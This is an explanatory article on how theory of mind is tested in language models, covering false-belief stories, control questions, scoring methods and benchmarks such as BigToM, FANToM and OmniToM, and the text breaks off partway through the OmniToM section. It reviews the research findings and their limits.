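# Theory of mind in language models: nested beliefs and fairness judgements in short stories

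## Background: beliefs, short stories and how answers are scored

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, knowledge and intentions, to someone and to reason from them. People use it when they explain a friend's odd behaviour by what the friend must have thought, or when they leave out what a listener already knows. Psychologists have studied it for more than forty years, mostly in young children, and often by telling a short story and asking about a character in it. In recent years researchers have given the same kind of story to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Some of the stories are about a girl who looks for a toy in the wrong place. Others are about what one character thinks another character thinks, or about whether someone deserved to be blamed or punished.

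The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because assuming they exist makes it possible to predict behaviour. In their experiment, an adult chimpanzee watched videotapes of a human actor facing a problem, such as shivering next to a broken heater. It then chose among photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as a lit wick for the heater. The chimpanzee consistently chose correctly, and Premack and Woodruff explained this by proposing that it understood what the actor was trying to do.

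A belief is whatever a person takes to be true, and it may be wrong. If Ann believes that the key is in the box when it is really in the drawer, she has a false belief. Philosophers call knowledge factive because a person can know only what is true, so Ann can know that the key is in the drawer only if it is there. *Knowledge before belief* (2020) stresses that a true belief is not enough for knowledge, since Ann might have made a lucky guess. In a short story, the practical matter is usually knowledge access, meaning whether the character saw, heard or was told the relevant fact.

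Intention concerns a person's aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the intention with which someone acts from an intention for the future, such as a plan to review an unopened book. Judgements of blame depend heavily on the first kind. For example, a host could serve the same nut cake to a guest with an allergy to please the guest or to hurt them, with or without knowing about the allergy.

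### The two classic stories

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was among the commentators who noticed a gap in the chimpanzee study. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, restate the point with an example. Suppose an animal knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees someone searching for food. It can expect the person to go to the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without thinking about the person's mind. Someone who knows only the facts will predict a character's behaviour just as well as someone who reasons about beliefs, unless the character is mistaken.

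Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this reasoning into a test for children in 1983, with a boy, Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate while he is out of the room. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, adapted the test for children with autism, and their simpler version, the Sally-Anne story, became the standard one. It has four steps:

| Event | Where the marble is | Where Sally believes it is |
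|---|---|---|
| Sally puts her marble in the basket | basket | basket |
| Sally leaves the room | basket | basket |
| Anne moves the marble to the box | box | basket |
| Sally comes back | box | basket |

The tester then asks where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, but a child who considers only where the marble actually is will pick the box.

Young children pick the box. In Wimmer and Perner's original study, whose abstract appears in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the first location in both of the stories they heard, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds. In *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pooled 178 studies and found that children moved from below chance to above it as they got older, across countries and versions of the task.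 Because the younger children scored below chance, they were following a wrong rule rather than guessing.

Testers may ask where Sally will look, where she thinks the marble is, or where she will say it is. "Where does Sally think it is?" is an explicit question because it is about her mental state. "Where will she look?" is an applied question because it is about her behaviour, and answering it requires inferring her mental state first. The two are so close in the Sally-Anne story that psychologists have often treated them as interchangeable, but the difference matters a good deal for language models.

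The second classic story is about a mislabelled container. In *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987) used a tube of Smarties, a British brand of chocolate sweets. *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (Barreau and Morton, 1999) describes the procedure. The experimenter shows a child the closed tube and asks what is in it, and the child says "Smarties". The experimenter opens the tube to show that it holds pencils, puts them back and closes the lid, then asks what the child thought was in the tube at the start. About 70% of three-year-olds answer "pencils", although they had just said "Smarties".

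That question is about the child's own earlier belief. In another version, the experimenter asks what an absent person who has never looked inside will think the tube contains. *Growing out of your own mind* (Sobel, 2023) calls this the "other" question. Stories for language models normally take this second form. A character finds a closed bag full of popcorn with the word "chocolate" on the label, and the model has to work out what the character believes is inside. Unlike Sally, who is wrong because she missed an event, this character is wrong because the label is misleading, so the reader has to know what people ordinarily infer from labels.

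### Control questions and true-belief versions

A wrong answer to the belief question can have little to do with beliefs. Bloom and German list some of what a child must do to pass the Sally-Anne test: follow two characters, notice that Sally could not have seen the move, remember both the old location and the new one, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Three-year-olds might have trouble with any of these.

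Researchers check for such failures with control questions, which are matched questions that test memory, comprehension or a shortcut instead of the ability being studied. The usual pair is a memory question (where did Sally put the marble at the beginning?) and a reality question (where is it now?). If a child answers both correctly but still says Sally will look in the box, forgetting the facts is a poor explanation for the error. Researchers often exclude children who fail the controls, and Wellman and colleagues excluded experimental conditions in which fewer than 60% of the children passed them.

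Perner, Leekam and Wimmer tested three explanations for the three-year-olds' errors: that the children forgot the essential facts, did not grasp the ordinary expectation behind the mistake (Smarties tubes contain Smarties), or misunderstood the question. The youngest children still had trouble when they remembered the facts and when the experimenters made the expectation and the question clearer.

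Memory plays some part, at least when children report their own past beliefs. Barreau and Morton recount experiments in which children posted a picture of Smarties into a box before they learned what was really in the tube. Later, 86% of them recalled their first belief correctly, compared with 44% of children who were given real Smarties instead. Since the cue affected how well children reported the same belief, failure on a single version of a task is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

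Another control keeps the story's structure but removes the mental state. Debbie Zaitchik introduced one such control, the false-photograph story, in 1990. As The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes it, Sally takes a Polaroid picture of the ball in its first location, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. A photograph can be out of date just as a belief can, but it is not a mental state. Three-year-olds fail this story too, which Bloom and German take as a reason to doubt that these children's trouble is specifically with beliefs. Older autistic children tend to pass it and fail the belief story, so the case for a specific difficulty with beliefs is much stronger for them.

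All of these controls help to interpret a wrong answer. A right answer needs checking too, because a model may have reached it by a shortcut that avoids the reasoning the question was meant to require. In the Sally-Anne story, for example, a model can answer correctly by naming the place where the object was first. A true-belief version guards against this shortcut: Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble, so she will look in the box. A model that always names the first location gets every false-belief story right and every true-belief story wrong, and a model that always names the current location does the reverse. Each rule scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of story.

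Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, compare the problem to the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a mark on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors register a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognised itself. True-belief versions of the stories detect the crudest rules of this kind, but subtler rules need their own controls.

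### How a language model takes the test

A model receives the story and the question as one piece of text, called the prompt. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that the model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a written answer, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

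Researchers can therefore score a model without letting it write anything. They end the prompt with an unfinished sentence, such as "Sally will look for her marble in the", and compare the probabilities of "basket" and "box". If the model gives "basket" 0.60 and "box" 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over all other tokens, then "basket" has 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), or 75%, of the probability shared by the two words, and the answer counts as correct. Because this method measures how strongly the model prefers one word as well as whether it is right, researchers can detect small shifts when they change one sentence of the story. The method requires access to the probabilities, which the companies that sell models do not always provide.

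Multiple choice is simpler to score because the model picks one option from a list, which leaves almost nothing to a grader's judgement. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a survey of theory of mind tests (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), points out that it is hard to tell from the chosen option alone whether the model understood the question. The list also helps the model by narrowing the possible answers to a few.

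Open answers avoid that but need a grader. A paragraph that mentions both containers is harder to mark than "In the basket, where she left it". Because human marking is slow, researchers often use a second language model instead. Chen and colleagues describe ToMChallenges, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with questions in fully constrained, semi-constrained and open form, which uses the model GPT-4 as its automatic grader. They note that the grades may be only as good as the grader's own theory of mind.

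Scores also depend on how much a model may write before it answers. In direct prompting, the tester asks only for the answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model first writes out its reasoning, for example that Sally was outside when Anne moved the marble, and that sentence becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its answer. Reasoning models do this without being asked, because their developers have trained them to produce reasoning tokens before they respond. When a prompt says "answer with one word", an ordinary model therefore answers at once, while a reasoning model may work through the whole story first.

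Some prompts give the model part of the reasoning. In SimToM, a method that Chen and colleagues include in their survey, the model first picks out the events that a given character is aware of, then answers the question from that shortened story. Sally's shortened story leaves out Anne's move, so the question becomes close to a memory question. A high score with such a prompt is still informative, but the person who wrote the prompt supplied the idea that the answer depends on Sally's view of events.

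### Chance and joint accuracy

A percentage score means little without the score expected from guessing, which is 50% with two options, 33% with three and 25% with four. Open answers have no fixed chance level, although a story that mentions only two containers comes close to offering two options. Luck matters more on small tests. Guessing will produce at least 14 correct answers to 20 two-option questions about 6% of the time, but almost never at least 140 out of 200, the same percentage. A score far below chance on a large test suggests a consistent wrong rule, as the three-year-olds' errors do.

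Averages over single questions can overstate how well a model follows a story. Many benchmarks include several questions about each story, for instance about reality, memory and each character's beliefs, and someone who has followed the story should get all of them right. Joint accuracy is the share of stories for which a model answers every related question correctly. Chen and colleagues trace the measure, under the name "story accuracy", to ToMi, a 2019 benchmark.

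The drop from one figure to the other can be steep. Take five questions per story, each of which a model answers correctly 90% of the time. If its errors are independent of one another, joint accuracy is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

or 59%. For someone guessing between two options on all five, it is 1 in 32, about 3%.

The independence assumption seldom holds for real errors. A model that averages 90% has a joint accuracy of 90% if all its mistakes fall in the same tenth of the stories. If no two mistakes fall in the same story, half the stories contain one, and joint accuracy is 50%.

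Joint scoring gives credit only when a model answers correctly for both a false-belief story and its matching true-belief version. It penalizes shortcuts more than other scoring methods do. A model that always names the first location averages 50% on single questions, but its joint accuracy is zero, below the 25% expected from random guessing between two locations.

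## False belief: predicting what a mistaken character will do

A model that sends Sally to the basket has given the right answer. The further claim, that it worked out what Sally believes, rests on four premises:

1. The model reliably answers false-belief stories correctly.
2. The stories are new to the model, so it cannot be repeating answers from its training text.
3. No shortcut that ignores the character's belief would produce the same answers.
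4. When a model answers new stories correctly and no shortcut explains the answers, the best explanation is that it infers beliefs.

Researchers have debated all four since early 2023, when a Stanford study first argued that language models might have acquired theory of mind as a by-product of learning language.

### Forty new stories

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) tested 11 models on 40 false-belief tasks. Twenty followed the Sally-Anne pattern and twenty used a mislabelled container. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021. The models' training text predates September 2021, so it is very unlikely to include these stories.

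Each task is a small family of stories. One family uses the popcorn bag labelled "chocolate", which a character called Sam comes across in four different situations:

| Version | What happens | What Sam should believe is inside |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Sam reads the label and does not look inside | chocolate |
| Open container | Sam looks inside, then reads the label | popcorn |
| Correct label | The label says "popcorn" | popcorn |
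| Informed character | A cousin tells Sam to ignore the label, and she believes him | popcorn |

Kosinski swapped "popcorn" and "chocolate" in each of the four stories to make eight in total, and followed each story with two prompts. One tests whether the model correctly identifies what is in the bag. The other tests whether it predicts what Sam believes is in the bag, by having her call a friend to say what she has found. A model solves the task only if it gets all 16 prompts right, which random guessing between the two words would achieve about once in 65,000 attempts.

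The small and older models solved no tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, with 90% of the container tasks and 60% of the Sally-Anne ones. Kosinski likens this to the performance of six-year-olds in the studies pooled by Wellman and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because no children took these 40 tasks. GPT-4 was also scored more strictly, since it needed 16 right answers to pass each task and studies of children seldom require that many.

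Kosinski added the true-belief versions only after critics and reviewers objected to an earlier draft, and scores fell. GPT-3-davinci-003, a model from November 2022, solved 90% of the original tasks. It solved 60% after Kosinski revised the stories and 20% once it also had to pass the true-belief versions. GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 75% with the same changes.

Part of davinci-003's collapse comes from the number of prompts in each task, which rises from four to 16 when the true-belief versions are included. A model that gets each prompt right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, would solve 66% of the four-prompt tasks and 19% of the 16-prompt ones, close to davinci-003's results. The drop shows that the model was unreliable, but only the pattern of stories it got wrong could show whether it was following a wrong rule, such as assuming that the character is always mistaken.

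### One altered story, step by step

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, did this with the same model, which he calls GPT-3.5. He changed two of Kosinski's stories in four ways each, and each change should alter either what the character believes or whose belief the question is about.

In the best-known alteration, the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" is made of transparent plastic, "so you can see what is inside". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label. She has to look at the bag to read it, and because the plastic is clear, she also sees the popcorn and recognises it. What she sees is better evidence than a label, so she believes the bag contains popcorn. A reader makes most of these inferences without noticing them.

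Ullman then had the model continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". It gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. He also tried an indirect prompt, in which Sam is delighted with her find and the model has to complete "She loves eating". The model gave "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%, so it passed this indirect test of Sam's belief after failing the direct one. An earlier draft of Ullman's paper reported failure on both prompts. He traced the difference to an accidental double space in the story, which had changed the second answer to "chocolate".

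The model did no better on the other alterations. It gave "chocolate" a 98% probability when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she believed had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the Sally-Anne story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves it to a box and leaves too. When asked where *Mark* thinks the cat is after both return, the model answered "basket" with 99% probability, even though Mark had moved the cat himself. The model seems to have learned a pattern in which people look for an object where it no longer is.

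Kosinski objects that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a handful of failures cannot show how often a model succeeds. Ullman replies by analogy that if a machine gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should average the results and conclude that it has learned 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it never learned the general method. Both points are sound. Ullman's cases are strong evidence against the claim that davinci-003 had a general ability to infer beliefs, but they don't show much about how often it would answer an ordinary story correctly.

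The multiplication analogy also assumes that anyone with the ability would find the altered stories easy, and Ullman had not tried them on people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave versions of his Sally-Anne alterations to 757 people. GPT models did poorly, as Ullman had found, but the people also failed half of the alterations. According to the team's reply to a referee, printed in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, people went wrong when the character could correct the belief only after coming back into the room, for instance by seeing the cat through a clear box. They did better when something before the return had already settled what the character believed, as when Mark phones John about the move.

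Some failures therefore tell us more about a model than others. Whether John "will look for" the cat in its old place depends on whether the reader imagines him glancing around first, and people get this question wrong too. The phone call and the question about Mark leave much less room for interpretation, so a failure there is better evidence that the model is not following beliefs.

### Misreading the scene or misreading the mind

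A defender of the models can also argue that a model may fail the transparent-bag test because it misunderstands the physical scene. Kosinski suggests that davinci-003 may have lacked the concept of transparency, as a child can fail an intelligence test item for not knowing what a regatta is. On this view, the model might represent Sam's belief correctly if it understood what she could see.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested the idea by supplying the missing steps one at a time. In their stories a transparent container holds, say, ice cream but has a label that says "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted to have found it, and the model fills in what she loves eating. If adding a step to the text raises the score, the model was probably failing to take that step by itself. The authors ran 14 such stories 20 times each for every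 wording, with these results:

| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She visualises what is inside, instead of recognising it | not run | 56% |
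| She recognises what the label says, instead of the contents | not run | 27% |

Scores near 20% are far below chance, so both models were consistently following the label. Spelling out the transparency made no difference, which rules out the simplest version of the defence, that the models just needed a plainer word than "transparent". Saying that Anna looks at the container helped somewhat. GPT-4 improved dramatically only when the story said that she recognised the contents. Neither a longer story nor a mention of Anna's thoughts produced the same gain (last two rows).

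Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching surface patterns, since the helpful sentence did not make the story more like a textbook false-belief story. But they say that the inference GPT-4 missed, from looking at something to recognising it, is arguably part of theory of mind. The helpful sentence nearly states what Anna knows, so the 90% shows that GPT-4 could put a character's stated knowledge ahead of a misleading label, but it had trouble working out that knowledge from what she could see.

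*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) reports an easier fix in a footnote. The footnote says that GPT-4 makes fewer errors on transparent objects when a sentence states that the character can see through the object, but it gives no scores. The paper treats these as errors about perception, not theory of mind. Its added sentence names the character, whereas the one that failed in the SCALPEL study said that "anyone" could see inside, which may explain the different results.

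The defence also covers only some of Ullman's cases, because a reader needs no physics to see that Sam cannot be misled by a label she cannot read, or that Mark knows where he put the cat. However, Ullman ran those stories only on davinci-003. GPT-4 passed a very similar control in Kosinski's popcorn task, assigning 99.6% to "popcorn" after the cousin's call.

### Matched pairs from a causal template

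Altering stories by hand is slow, and every change risks adding a new difficulty. Gandhi and colleagues designed their benchmark, BigToM, so that the false-belief and true-belief versions of a story would differ as little as possible. They started from a causal template in which a character's perceptions shape her beliefs, and her beliefs and desires together produce her actions. GPT-4 then wrote one sentence for each slot in the template, and a program assembled the sentences into stories.

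One story is about Noor, a barista who wants to make a latte with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The two versions of the story are identical up to the next sentence, in which Noor either sees the swap or does not. The 5,000 test items come from 200 filled-in templates and include controls in which the event changes nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play.

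The pairing matters because a model that overlooked the swap altogether would still say that Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk, which is right in the false-belief story and wrong in its twin. The authors therefore credit a model with the false-belief answer only if it also passes the twin. The table gives GPT-4's scores without worked examples or a request to reason first, for stories that leave Noor's initial belief unstated:

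| Question | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Noor believe, given what she saw? | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| What will Noor do, given what she saw? | 98% | 81% | 79% |
| What does Noor believe, given what she does? | 86% | 53% | 40% |

When the story stated the initial belief ("Noor believes that the milk pitcher contains oat milk"), GPT-4's true-belief score on the first question fell from 99% to 91%. Several other models did much worse, apparently because they gave the stated belief as their answer. A test made only of false-belief stories would not have shown this problem, because the stated belief is the right answer in those stories.

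Even with paired stories, a model could answer the first two kinds of question by learning that "sees" goes with the new state of affairs and "does not see" with the old one. The third kind removes that cue. The story says only that Noor uses the milk in the pitcher, and the model must infer that she missed the swap. GPT-4 answered both versions of a story correctly only 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing. People found these items hard too, scoring 82% on the true-belief versions and 72% on the false-belief ones. The paper attributes this to real uncertainty about what the character noticed.

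GPT-4 scored about as well on a second set of stories, written by another model, Claude 2, as on the stories it had written itself. The second set was a check on whether GPT-4 had an advantage in answering questions about its own stories.

### What 41 open models learned from text

Studies of two or three commercial models cannot show which properties of a model matter, since companies rarely disclose size or training data. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) instead used 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models come from five families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

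The 192 passages come from 12 stories of the Sally-Anne type. In one, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge either while he is out or while he is there. The authors also varied which location the passage mentions first, which it mentions last, and whether the final sentence says that David *thinks* the wine is somewhere or that he goes to look for it there. For each passage they computed the log odds of the two locations,

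log P(garage) − log P(fridge),

which is positive when the model favours the garage and negative when it favours the fridge.

A model counted as sensitive to what David knows if its log odds for the garage were reliably lower when he saw the move. This is a weaker standard than accuracy. Suppose a model's log odds are 2.0 when David is away and 0.5 when he is present. They fall when he sees the move, but the model still picks the garage both times and so gets the true-belief passage wrong.

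Even by this weaker standard, only 14 of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive. Average accuracy was 56.4%, a little above the 50% expected from guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, while people scored 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Once size was taken into account, neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, had a reliable effect.

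An older result fits this pattern but adds little independent support because it comes from the same passages and the same human answers. In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, which presents a set of six experiments known as EPITOME, Jones, Trott and Bergen report 74% for a version of GPT-3 and 83% for people. The human figure somewhat overstates how well people do, because the analysis excluded 513 of the 1,156 participants for failing a check on where the object had been.

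Models favoured the original location more strongly after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after a sentence about where he looks, and this difference was greater in larger models. Trott and colleagues then found the same pattern in the human data. This is probably because people often say "he thinks" when they suspect he is wrong, so the verb is a cue to a false belief. A model can use that cue without tracking what each character saw.

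The study uses both effects to test how much of human performance the statistics of language could explain. The models learned from text, so their predictions give an estimate of what word patterns alone can supply. If people relied only on such patterns, knowing whether David saw the move would not help predict their answers once a model's log odds were known, but it did help for all 41 models. The effect of "thinks" in people, however, was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models. Word patterns could therefore explain how people respond to the verb, but in these models they fall well short of explaining how people respond to what David knows. Larger models came closer to the human answers, so scale may explain part of the shortfall.

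### Frontier models, and what a pass would mean

These modest scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026. The 41 models are small and older, and the authors scored them on the next word, with no chance to reason first. They left out closed, state-of-the-art systems and think it plausible that these would do better. In the tests by Strachan and colleagues, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (70B) were already at ceiling on the standard story, as were people, and nearly perfect on freshly written ones. By November 2026, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) started from success on the classic task and examined how models achieve it, although it too used older open models. It would be surprising if a 2026 frontier model failed the plain Sally-Anne story. Results on the altered stories are harder to predict,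 because GPT-4 was nearly perfect on standard items but scored 20% on those with transparent containers.

Success on newly written stories is less convincing if they only change the names and objects in a familiar script. A referee for Strachan and colleagues objected that their new items kept the Sally-Anne formula, and offered a variation. Anna leaves her purse with Beth, who thinks about taking the concert tickets out but moves them to another pocket only after Anna returns. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the original pocket, as if she had missed the move, though this is only one example.

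Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, ask for tests with "radically different patterns" for this reason. They add that a model which wrongly attributes a false belief when the container is transparent has probably been explicitly trained on such tasks. The human errors on Ullman's stories weaken that inference, since people can also apply a familiar script where it doesn't fit. Kosinski regards exposure to similar stories as part of the explanation rather than an objection to it, because children also seem to learn about minds partly from stories and conversations about people who see things differently.

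Even if a model passed every variation, the fourth premise would still be open to dispute. Ullman argues that one can trust these tests for children and still doubt a machine that passes them, because people judge minds by what they know of the process behind the behaviour as well as by the behaviour. For example, people don't feel rude ignoring a recorded voice that wishes them a nice day. In early evidence about the process in language models, Sahin and colleagues found components in a Qwen model that respond when a representation, whether a belief or a photograph, no longer matches the world.

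## Knowledge: tracking who has learned what

Sally has a false belief about where her marble is. A friend who has never heard of the marble has no belief about it and simply doesn't know where it is. A reader has to work out what Sally believes to predict where she will look, but only has to check whether the fact ever reached the friend to decide whether she knows it.

Models sometimes confuse what someone believes with what is true. *Belief in the Machine*, a benchmark of 13,000 questions on fact, belief and knowledge, includes some in which a user states a mistaken belief and then asks whether they hold it. In one example, the user says they believe that "octothorpe" is another name for the % symbol. The correct answer is that they do believe this, but one model answered no because the word refers to the # symbol.

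It is hard for the reader of a story to judge whether a fact has reached a particular character, because the reader sees the whole text, including what people said while others were out of the room, and the text seldom lists what each character has heard. The natural mistake is to credit every character with the reader's own knowledge, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. As in the Sally-Anne story, only a question about a character who missed something can reveal this mistake. SimpleToM, a benchmark discussed later, includes direct questions about whether a character is aware of such a fact. Other tests use several kinds of questions about the same gap between what the reader knows and what a character knows.

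### FANToM: one gap, six questions

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, built a benchmark from 256 conversations in which people leave and rejoin. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee, and Linda tells David and Sally about her golden retriever. Kailey comes back, but nobody repeats the breed. The benchmark then asks about this gap in six ways:

| Question | Form of answer | Right answer |
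|---|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | free | She doesn't know |
| The same question | two options | She doesn't know |
| Who knows the correct answer to "What breed is Linda's dog?" | list | Linda, David, Sally |
| Does David know the correct answer? | yes or no, for each person | Yes |
| Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | list | Linda, David, Sally |
| Does Sally know this? | yes or no, for each person | Yes |

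The third and fourth questions test "answerability", so the model has to find the breed before it can work out who knows it. The last two give the breed and ask only who has access to that information.

Kim and colleagues chose conversations because narrators tend to give the answer away, for example by adding that Carlos "did not see this". They also wrote the wrong answers to share more words with the conversation than the right answers do. A model that finds the passage about the dog and repeats it will therefore answer that Kailey thinks it is a golden retriever. GPT-3-davinci-003, the model that Ullman tested, chose the right option only 17.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, although it answered factual questions about the same conversations fairly well.

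### Right in one format, wrong in another

The most revealing results come from comparing formats. The last column below is joint accuracy for each question set, leaving out the free answers:

| | Belief, two options | List who can answer | List who has access | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023), direct prompting | 73.3% | 37.8% | 36.4% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), chain of thought | 80.6% | 51.1% | 63.6% | 26.6% |
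| Flan-T5-XL, trained on FANToM | 93.4% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 53.7% |
| People | 93.8% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 87.5% |

Kim and colleagues call it "illusory theory of mind" when a model answers some questions correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning. For example, Kailey doesn't know the breed because she wasn't there to hear it. If a model picks "she doesn't know" and then lists Kailey among those who know, it probably reached the first answer without that reasoning. Flan-T5-XL, a small model trained on FANToM conversations about other topics, almost matched people on the two-option question but answered every question correctly in only about half of the sets.

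The formats aren't equally hard, though. Guessing gets 50% on the two-option question, while a list is marked wrong if it has one name too many or too few. Each set has about 3.8 yes-or-no answerability questions, and GPT-4 scored 85.9 on them. If that score were plain accuracy rather than F1, a related measure, and the errors were independent, GPT-4 would get every person right in about 56% of sets. Its lists were correct in only 37.8%, so the need to be right about several people explains some of the gap but not all. The inconsistency is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't using one reliable record of who had heard what. It is weaker evidence for the conclusion of *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?* (Kim, 2023) that no existing model showed signs of a coherent theory of mind.

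The human figure is also rough. Eleven students answered 32 sets of questions and got 28 completely right, which is compatible with a true rate from about 72% to 95%. The students also skipped the yes-or-no questions, which the researchers considered redundant after the lists, so they had fewer chances to make a mistake than the models did.

### The 2026 rerun

Lukas Frei ran FANToM on newer models in 2026. GPT-5.5 got everything right in 67.4% of sets, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. These scores are much higher than GPT-4's 12.3%, but the two tests differ in important ways.

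To save time and money, Frei used 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets, keeping its mix of conversation lengths, belief complexity, and accessible and inaccessible information. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, far too small to explain the rise. The change in grading may explain some of it. The 2023 software searched each answer for particular words and names, so it could mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing, whereas Frei had a language model, GPT-5.4-nano, grade the answers. Only regrading GPT-4's old answers would show how much this change contributed.

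The 12.3% is also an unreliable baseline, because the same version of GPT-4 scored 4.1% when Kim and colleagues retested it in October 2023. If the 2026 models reasoned before answering, GPT-4's 26.6% with chain of thought is a fairer comparison. The score has more than doubled even from that figure, so the 2023 verdict is out of date, but GPT-5.5 is still about 20 points below the students.

The remaining errors are mostly of two kinds. In the first, a model fails to account for a character's absence. In one conversation, Josue describes how volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador changed his priorities. Nathaniel joins afterwards and talks about a different life-changing experience. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as knowing Josue's story, apparently because Josue had told it to the group.

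Other answers are too cautious. In one example, Cheyenne, Jada and Cash are discussing support networks when Tatianna joins and describes using her own experience of overcoming challenges to help others. Jada replies that this is turning a challenge into an opportunity, and Cash hears her. Frei considers that remark enough to settle what they had learned, but GPT-5.5 required a more explicit statement. On list questions, this caution leads models to leave out people who do know.

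Models already made both kinds of error in 2023, listing people who didn't know something more often than they left out people who did. Chain of thought reduced the first error but increased the second for most models. Making a model more careful about who was absent may therefore also make it fail more often to recognise that people know what they heard.

Some answers marked wrong may reflect flaws in the benchmark. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The test question is whether Collin believes Nina knows about the tradition. The official answer is that he thinks she doesn't, because she wasn't there for the explanation. The model answered that he thinks she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. The model's reading is sensible and arguably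 better than the official one.

The strangeness probably comes from how the researchers generated the conversations. In their instructions, they described a character who joins as one who "comes back after leaving", and in at least one published example a man says "I'm back" without having appeared before. Human checkers removed about 8.6% of the question sets as faulty, but they evidently missed some. When a reader of the rerun suggested that the models might be tracking identity rather than access, Frei agreed that the failures had competing explanations and proposed grading the reasoning as well as the answer.

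### OmniToM: writing down what everyone believes

A model's account of the characters' beliefs can be compared with a reference, whereas its reasoning can be hard to grade. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 895 stories from ToMBench, an earlier multiple-choice benchmark, and 22,343 labelled statements of fact and belief.

In the first stage, the model reads a story and lists the facts and each character's beliefs. For example, Xiao Hong wants a bigger office that her colleague Xiao Li occupies. One fact is that Xiao Li occupies the office, and one of Xiao Hong's beliefs is that she must persuade him to leave. A second model, GPT-5, matches the list against the reference. The score, F1, combines precision P (the share of the model's statements that match the reference) with recall R (the share of the reference that the model found):

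F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a model lists 20 statements and 12 of them each match a different one of the 24 reference statements, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.55.

In the second stage, the model receives the reference statements and labels each one in seven dimensions. Under the benchmark's rules, Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket would be labelled like this:

| Dimension | What the label records | Sally's belief |
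|---|---|---|
| Order | how deeply the belief is nested | 1 |
| Truth status | whether the story bears it out | false |
| Knowledge access | whether it is private, shared by some or public | private |
| Representation | whether the text states or implies it | implicit |
| Content type | what it is about | location |
| Mental source | how she came to hold it | memory |
| Context | any special framing, such as deception | temporal (out of date) |

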